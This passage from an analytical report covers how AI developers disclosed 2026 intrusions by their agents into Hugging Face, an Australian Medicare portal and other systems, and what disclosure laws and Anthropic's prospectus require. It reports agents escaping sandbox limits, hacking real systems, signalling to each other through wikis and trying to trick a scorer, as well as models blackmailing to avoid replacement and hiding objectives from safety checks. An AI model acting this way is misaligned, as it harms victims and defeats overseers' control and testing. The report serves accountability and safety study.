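Meta and Google may have told the victims or the public more than press accounts mention, so an unknown date is not a sign of secrecy.

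### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, describing a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system. It had detected the break-in earlier that week, but nobody had yet linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, though only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI explained in a technical report on 26 August how it discovered its part in the attack. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff who investigated found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, two of which it had already replaced while dealing with the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned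 that it was responsible.

OpenAI announced its involvement the following day. In its post, OpenAI (2026) said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do. The post described one of the models as "pre-release", but OpenAI corrected this a week later, explaining that the model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release.

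OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed some earlier signs and failed to act on others. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June another alert led staff to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server that supplied software packages. They took the server offline, told the software's maker about the flaw the next day, and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

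OpenAI said the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how significant the agents' messages were. The public knows about most of these missed signs only because OpenAI described them, which counts in favour of its report.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* quotes the defence minister as saying that the portal held totals on the use of medical services but no personal health records.

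The best record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It reported the flaw to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, through an email address for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

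The public heard about the breach from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and other officials, as Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported on 24 September. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready, so the government was at least partly responsible for the final two weeks of public silence.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might not have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email.

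### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic started looking for intrusions because OpenAI had announced one. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and identified three incidents the next day. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything. In the incident Anthropic considered most serious, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

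Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, meant that they did. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that the three companies' incidents were linked to one contractor. Meta disclosed its case six days after Anthropic.

Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Google confirmed this in September, after press reports. According to bzh.life, the test was considered the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest intrusion dates from April.

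### How long each step took

Where the dates allow, the table separates the time a company took to discover an intrusion from the time it then took to report it. When only the month is known, the range runs from the first day of that month to the last. Meta is missing because only one of its dates is known.

| Case | Event to discovery by the company | Discovery to telling the victim | Event to public knowledge |
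|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 5 days |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 43 to 54 days | 29 to 40 days | Up to 97 days |
| Anthropic, earliest incident | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 91 to 120 days |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | 93 to 152 days |

The public waited about as long for Anthropic's disclosure as for news of the Medicare breach, but nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before it knew about the intrusions. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. Anthropic still bears some responsibility for its slow discovery, since it had the records of its tests all along. It admitted that a more thorough review of them or real-time monitoring could have exposed the problem sooner.

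The other known intrusions suggest that such delays are common. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, listed 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. The median includes the time companies took to discover the harm, so it does not show how long they waited to disclose it once they knew.

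### The reasons the companies gave for waiting

OpenAI's main explanation for the Medicare delay, which Kwon gave to the inquiry, was that it was still investigating and wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He said the company had since learned that it was better to inform them even with partial information. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said OpenAI had written to a general inbox instead of calling a minister because staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

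The need to investigate is a good reason to delay a public statement, as the correction to OpenAI's first post about the Hugging Face attack shows. It is a much weaker reason to delay telling the victim, because the victim's records could help the investigation. OpenAI traced the attack within a day of the alert partly because the two companies compared their findings.

Companies also hold back details under coordinated vulnerability disclosure. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July did not name the software its agents had exploited to reach the internet. OpenAI and the software's maker were still fixing the flaw. But the same practice required OpenAI to warn Services Australia quickly and privately. The agent had found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. Anyone else who found that flaw could have used it during the four weeks or more when OpenAI knew about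 it and the agency did not.

Protecting the victims was another reason for withholding information. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days before its public statement and did not name them. It also said it could release only one transcript for now, from the run in which Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The others might have identified the victims or their weaknesses. Readers therefore had to rely on Anthropic's account of its models' reasoning during their attacks on real systems, including its claim that they mostly believed they were in a simulation.

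### What outside investigators could examine

Hugging Face is the only case in the table for which independent researchers are known to have studied the agents' records. Three people from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated this way and about 700 joined the attack.

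OpenAI wrote in its first post that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The investigators, METR and Redwood, found instead that most of the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. This is more worrying because the people running a test rely on its scorer to measure what a model can do.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigators were to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the starting date as 26 June but agrees that virtually all the transcripts came from 7 July onwards. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach,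 and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Outsiders therefore had no independent check on the missed warnings or on what managers knew.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, except where the text noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. An investigator that needs to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

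A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself has asked for more access, so that investigators can run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

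In OpenAI's defence, it invited the investigators while its own inquiry was still under way. They first visited for two days, and when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. Nobody is known to have had comparable access to the records of intrusions by Anthropic's, Meta's or Google's agents. Anthropic was discussing a review with METR in July and was still planning one about a month later.

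### What the delays seem to depend on

Severity explains fairly well how quickly OpenAI informed the victims in its two main cases, but it does not explain Anthropic's speed. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack unprecedented and informed the victim the same day it found the link. The Medicare agent took statistics, and Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", so staff may have seen no urgency. Anthropic's incidents were also much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, yet it contacted its victims within three days.

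The chance of outside discovery explains the two cases as well as the seriousness of the intrusions does. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, while Services Australia had noticed nothing. The more serious intrusion was also the more visible one, so it is impossible to tell which factor mattered.

There is little sign that legal duties affected any of the delays. Kwon spoke of trying to find a standard for OpenAI's "voluntary actions", and Australia was still considering whether to require companies to report AI-related security incidents. Information Age and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) report that OpenAI would support such a rule.

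Whether a company was a public benefit corporation or an ordinary one explains little about how it disclosed intrusions. OpenAI was a public benefit corporation throughout, yet it took less than a day to tell one victim and more than four weeks to tell another. Meta and Google were both ordinary corporations, but Meta disclosed its own case, while Google confirmed one that the press had already reported.

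Experience may matter more. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic's review, and three of the companies disclosed intrusions within 15 days. After the criticism in Australia, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon attributed the speed to new real-time monitoring, which raises an alarm when a model in training misuses the internet, though embarrassment probably helped too.

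### Prediction 6: would outsiders have found out anyway?

Under prediction 6, companies disclose more when they expect outsiders to find out, so they should confirm known events quickly and report hidden ones slowly. Several cases fit. OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face had published, and Google spoke after the press did. In early September, Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. Reuters had already reported that the agents had taken over a German wiki. The Medicare delay also fits, since the victim was unlikely to notice.

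Later reports also came from outsiders. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, the public learned from Reuters, which had seen internal posts, that Meta's assistant Muse had read an employee's private messages. The security company NewCore revealed that xAI's agents had made 31 attempts to get into its employees' accounts. However, these problems occurred in products people were using, and outsiders are more likely to notice those than events in a test.

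Anthropic is the main exception. It published within six days of finding the intrusions, even though its victims had not detected them. A sincere safety mission would explain this, and Anthropic urged other developers to do similar reviews. But the risk of exposure had also risen by then. Irregular knew about the incidents, the malicious package had run on 15 real systems, and OpenAI's announcement had given security staff a reason to check their records. Anthropic could also compare itself favourably with OpenAI, and its post listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

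OpenAI's later notifications also fit the prediction poorly. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported the total on 2 October. OpenAI was then spending over $500,000 a day to search its records, going back to November 2025. Many of those organisations might never have found out about the activity by themselves. A company that reported only what others would discover would not spend so much to find more. However, OpenAI was already under investigation and may have judged that the search was worth the money to avoid further surprises.

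### Prediction 4: promises that only insiders could check

Prediction 4 is that companies keep promises more reliably when outsiders can check them. In July OpenAI promised to publish more details of the Hugging Face attack, and delivered a 37-page report. On 28 July it also said it would continue to notify the owners of services its agents had used. Only OpenAI knew who they were. It had recorded the Medicare breach at least two weeks before the report was published, and wrote to Services Australia 15 days after publication.

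This supports the prediction only modestly, because the promise had no deadline and OpenAI seems to have had no settled rule to break. A security team with billions of runs to review could also fall behind even if nobody meant the promise to be just for show. OpenAI's handling of the test environment fits decoupling more closely. The environment was officially isolated from the internet, but when staff saw in June that agents were getting around its limits, they let the test continue. However, OpenAI revealed this itself, and its leaders apparently did not know how serious the problem was.

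Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no intrusions like OpenAI's into Australian government sites. Outsiders cannot verify this claim, but it could be true, so it is not evidence of a gap between policy and practice.

### Why five cases cannot settle the predictions

Only three of the five cases in the table have enough dates to calculate how long the company waited to disclose the intrusion after discovering it, and two of those involve OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic's search and the search in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach, so that one event may have led to most of the disclosures that followed.

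The larger problem is still that outsiders don't know how many intrusions companies have hidden. Suppose a company's agents commit 20 intrusions, victims notice five, and the company discloses those five and five others. It has hidden ten of the 15 intrusions it could hide, but it looks candid because half of its ten disclosures are about intrusions that nobody else had noticed.

OpenAI could allow a better test of prediction 6 by publishing data on its notifications to more than 100 organisations. Without naming the victims, it would need to state when it discovered each intrusion, how serious the intrusion was, when it told the victim, and whether the victim already knew. If OpenAI was quicker to tell victims who already knew than victims of equally serious intrusions who did not, that would support the prediction. The data would still leave out any intrusion that OpenAI had missed or decided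 not to report.

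## Disclosure required by law and by securities rules

Legal duties seem to have had little effect on how quickly companies reported their agents' intrusions in 2026. American AI companies had even more freedom in spring 2025, because no US law required them to publish safety tests of a new model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used that freedom differently.

### System cards in spring 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. Critics said the card lacked detail, and Google added more at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a transparency promise it had made at a 2024 international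 AI summit in Seoul.

Anthropic published a system card of about 120 pages with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. Anthropic's researchers had designed the scenario so that the model could do little except accept its replacement or resort to blackmail. The model chose blackmail in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

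The headlines were about Claude, but other companies' models behaved much the same. In June Anthropic put 16 models from several developers through a similar test, described in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 per cent and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that its rivals' models did this too, but it published its code so others could repeat the test.

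Anthropic thus got the worst publicity for a problem that most developers shared, because it had tested for it and reported the results. In the earlier worked example, the company gained only 0.5 by publishing its paper, so very little bad publicity would be enough to stop it from publishing. A law that requires every developer to publish can reduce this penalty, provided the developers run similar tests. If developers choose their own tests, the one with the most thorough tests will still look worst.

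Headlines would also mislead less if companies reported test results from both before and after adding safeguards, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen et al., 2025) recommends. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 60 of 100 questions about making a dangerous virus, but to only two after its developer trains it to refuse and adds filters. The first score shows roughly what someone could get by stealing the weights or defeating the safeguards, and the second shows what an ordinary customer could get. Publishing only the first makes the product look more dangerous than it is, while publishing only the second conceals how much depends on the safeguards.

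Publishing the higher number lets attackers see which models are worth stealing. The distinction also suits some dangers better than others, because a filter can block an answer about viruses, but a tendency to blackmail is part of how the trained model behaves.

Voluntary promises can also change without much notice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the fourth level of its safety scale, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without having fully kept that promise. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024 and that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered tests to warn that a model was approaching the threshold, and those were missing. Anthropic did not mention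 dropping the promise in its main list of policy changes, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed the change.

### What the statutes require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written partly to make such promises legally binding. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This requirement would have exposed a change like Anthropic's much sooner.

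New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's law. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models more widely and imposes extra duties on those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

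| Law | What the public gets | What authorities get | What a developer may remove from the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The framework; a report with each new model, summarising catastrophic-risk tests and outsiders' part in them | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Trade secrets and anything that endangers cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
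| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act and code | A summary of the training data; summaries of the framework and model report where needed to manage systemic risk | The full framework and model report; serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

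Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor could compare a company's published framework with what its staff do, much as METR compared the public and confidential versions of Anthropic's risk report. The value of an audit would depend on what the auditor is allowed to see and who pays for the audit.

None of these laws requires a company to publish a research paper or a method. If the model in the earlier hacking test were a prototype that the company never released, the break-in would not appear in California's public report, which is due only when a developer releases a model. If the company thought the ability created a catastrophic risk, it would summarise that risk for California's emergency services office. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The public could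 not obtain the summary, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law.

Confidential reporting makes sense for a result that would help attackers, and a government can act on a warning without publishing it. But other developers and independent experts, whom Kolt and colleagues wanted to include in reporting, cannot learn from a confidential report or check it for mistakes.

SB 53's rule on redactions may be useful to outsiders. A company that redacts a document covered by the law must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This would make it harder for a company to cite competition and safety together, as OpenAI did when it withheld details about GPT-4, though a company could still label information as dangerous when it mainly wanted to hide it from rivals.

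The incident rules would have given the victims of the 2026 intrusions only limited help. Developers report to the state, and SB 53 does not require them to warn the organisation their model broke into. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies, and the Medicare breach probably does not.

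### Enforcement and compliance so far

Authorities have had little time to enforce these laws. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and New York's law is not yet in force. Only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

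In an early dispute over California's SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with a high level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. SB 53 makes companies follow their frameworks but largely lets them choose what to put in them, so violations are harder to prove when a framework is vaguely worded.

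The lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI in November 2026, partly over its statements about safety testing, is still undecided.

It is hard to tell whether companies keep their commitments unless they disclose what they do. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would have scored badly.

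SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a prosecutor would struggle to win a case over the kind of careful understatement METR found in Anthropic's public risk report.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Before selling shares to the public, an American company must publish a prospectus that describes, among other things, the main risks of investing in it. Buyers can sue if the prospectus is misleading or leaves out something important. Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, on 1 June 2026. It made the prospectus public on 26 October.

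Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Both companies wrote under the same rules, so the law alone cannot explain the difference, though page count is a crude measure of candour.

Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also conceded that people had got around its safeguards and might do so again. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic could not guarantee it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are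 Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning that it might discover some abilities only after releasing a model and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

Anthropic also told investors that its tests might become less reliable. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that a draft Reuters reviewed in September described models' possible awareness of being tested as "a significant limitation" on Anthropic's ability to assess their safety. In the October filing, quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Its models also do a growing share of its safety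 research, so a model with hidden aims could undermine the work meant to detect them. Readers of any system card cannot tell whether a good result means that the model was safe or that it had recognised the test.

Investors learned less about what Anthropic does to reduce these risks. According to Wang and Soni, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain in the September draft, but did not disclose how much it spent on that work. Anthropic separately published a figure for safety computing that month, but it covered only one week and is a poor basis for estimating a year's budget.

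The prospectus also covers harm to other people mainly where it could become a cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants the company to publish a separate statement of public risks. He runs the register of AI harms that he used for the comparison, so he has some stake in the idea. But he is right that securities rules exist to protect people who buy shares, and that a danger can be grave for the public without being large enough to affect profits.

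The warnings most relevant to publication concern Anthropic's public statements. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic told investors that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning that the company's position on safety could bring scrutiny or disproportionate regulation. Both warnings presumably apply to research papers and system cards, which are full of statements about risk, though neither warning singles out papers. They confirm that the company regards legal exposure as a real drawback of openness, which outsiders could previously only infer. Anthropic also wrote that it believed the market would reward safe AI systems, so it evidently expects some commercial benefit from its reputation for care.

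### Whether securities law produces candour

The State of AI, a website, argues that talking about catastrophe used to have few downsides for Anthropic and helped it stand out from competitors. A risk factor is different because the company is legally liable for what it discloses there to people deciding whether to buy its shares. On this view, the law gives managers a reason to admit weaknesses they would leave out of a blog post.

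Lawyers avoid liability differently, by listing everything that might go wrong in language too general to be false. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Long lists protect the company but do not help readers tell a likely disaster from a remote one.

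*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the filing, describes such documents as mostly repetitious boilerplate and says Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He objected that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company, but didn't say whether its leaders share them. Nolan notes, however, that Dario Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

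Anthropic has described blackmail by its models in both its 2025 system card and its prospectus, so the two disclosures can be compared directly. The system card gives the test scenario, the choices open to the model and the 84 per cent rate. In the prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic wrote that future models could show "behaviour resembling blackmail" and did not allege that Claude behaves this way now. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* also complained that the September draft listed as possibilities things that developers had already reported.

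Courts do not always accept this kind of wording. In 2021 an American appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for describing security failures as only possible after the company had found a flaw that exposed Google+ users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic's position is stronger because the blackmail happened in a staged test with no real victim, and Anthropic had published the result itself.

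The wording about faster research is more troubling. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". Anthropic may have meant a further acceleration, but an investor reading only that sentence would probably not guess that the company's confidential risk report already included an estimate of a nearly twofold acceleration.

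Anthropic's prospectus openly describes the kinds of danger but gives only a vague idea of their size. A good system card is more useful to anyone studying dangerous capabilities, because it contains results that someone can check. The prospectus matters more as a record of what Anthropic's managers knew. If one of these dangers materialises, they cannot easily claim that nobody foresaw it.

### Predictions 4 and 6

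Prediction 4 is that companies keep promises more reliably when outsiders can check them. The events of spring 2025 count against it. Anyone could see that GPT-4.1 had no system card and that Gemini's was late, yet both companies put up with the criticism. Anthropic's unkept promise about ASL-4 was public too, though a reader had to compare old and new versions of a long policy to notice. Public visibility seems to have little effect when the only penalty is a few days of complaint.

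The new laws raise that penalty and may eventually allow a better test of the prediction. California officials will have confidential summaries of internal risks, which they can compare with what each company publishes. If the public reports are consistently more reassuring, as METR found in its one comparison, that would support the prediction. But outsiders may never see the result, because the state's annual reports on the incidents and warnings it receives, due from 2027, must be anonymous.

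Prediction 6, that companies disclose more when outsiders would find out anyway, also fits the evidence from 2025 poorly. OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1, even though any paying developer could test the model and Anthropic did so within about two months. Anthropic reported blackmail in a contrived scenario that outsiders might not have tried for a long time.

The prospectus fits the prediction better, because most of the dangers in it were already public and the draft omitted safety spending, which nobody outside could calculate. But legal requirements explain this at least as well. Companies list known dangers in a prospectus because they could be sued for leaving them out, and no rule clearly required Anthropic to state its safety budget. As more disclosure becomes compulsory, it will become harder to tell from a company's reports what it would have revealed by choice.
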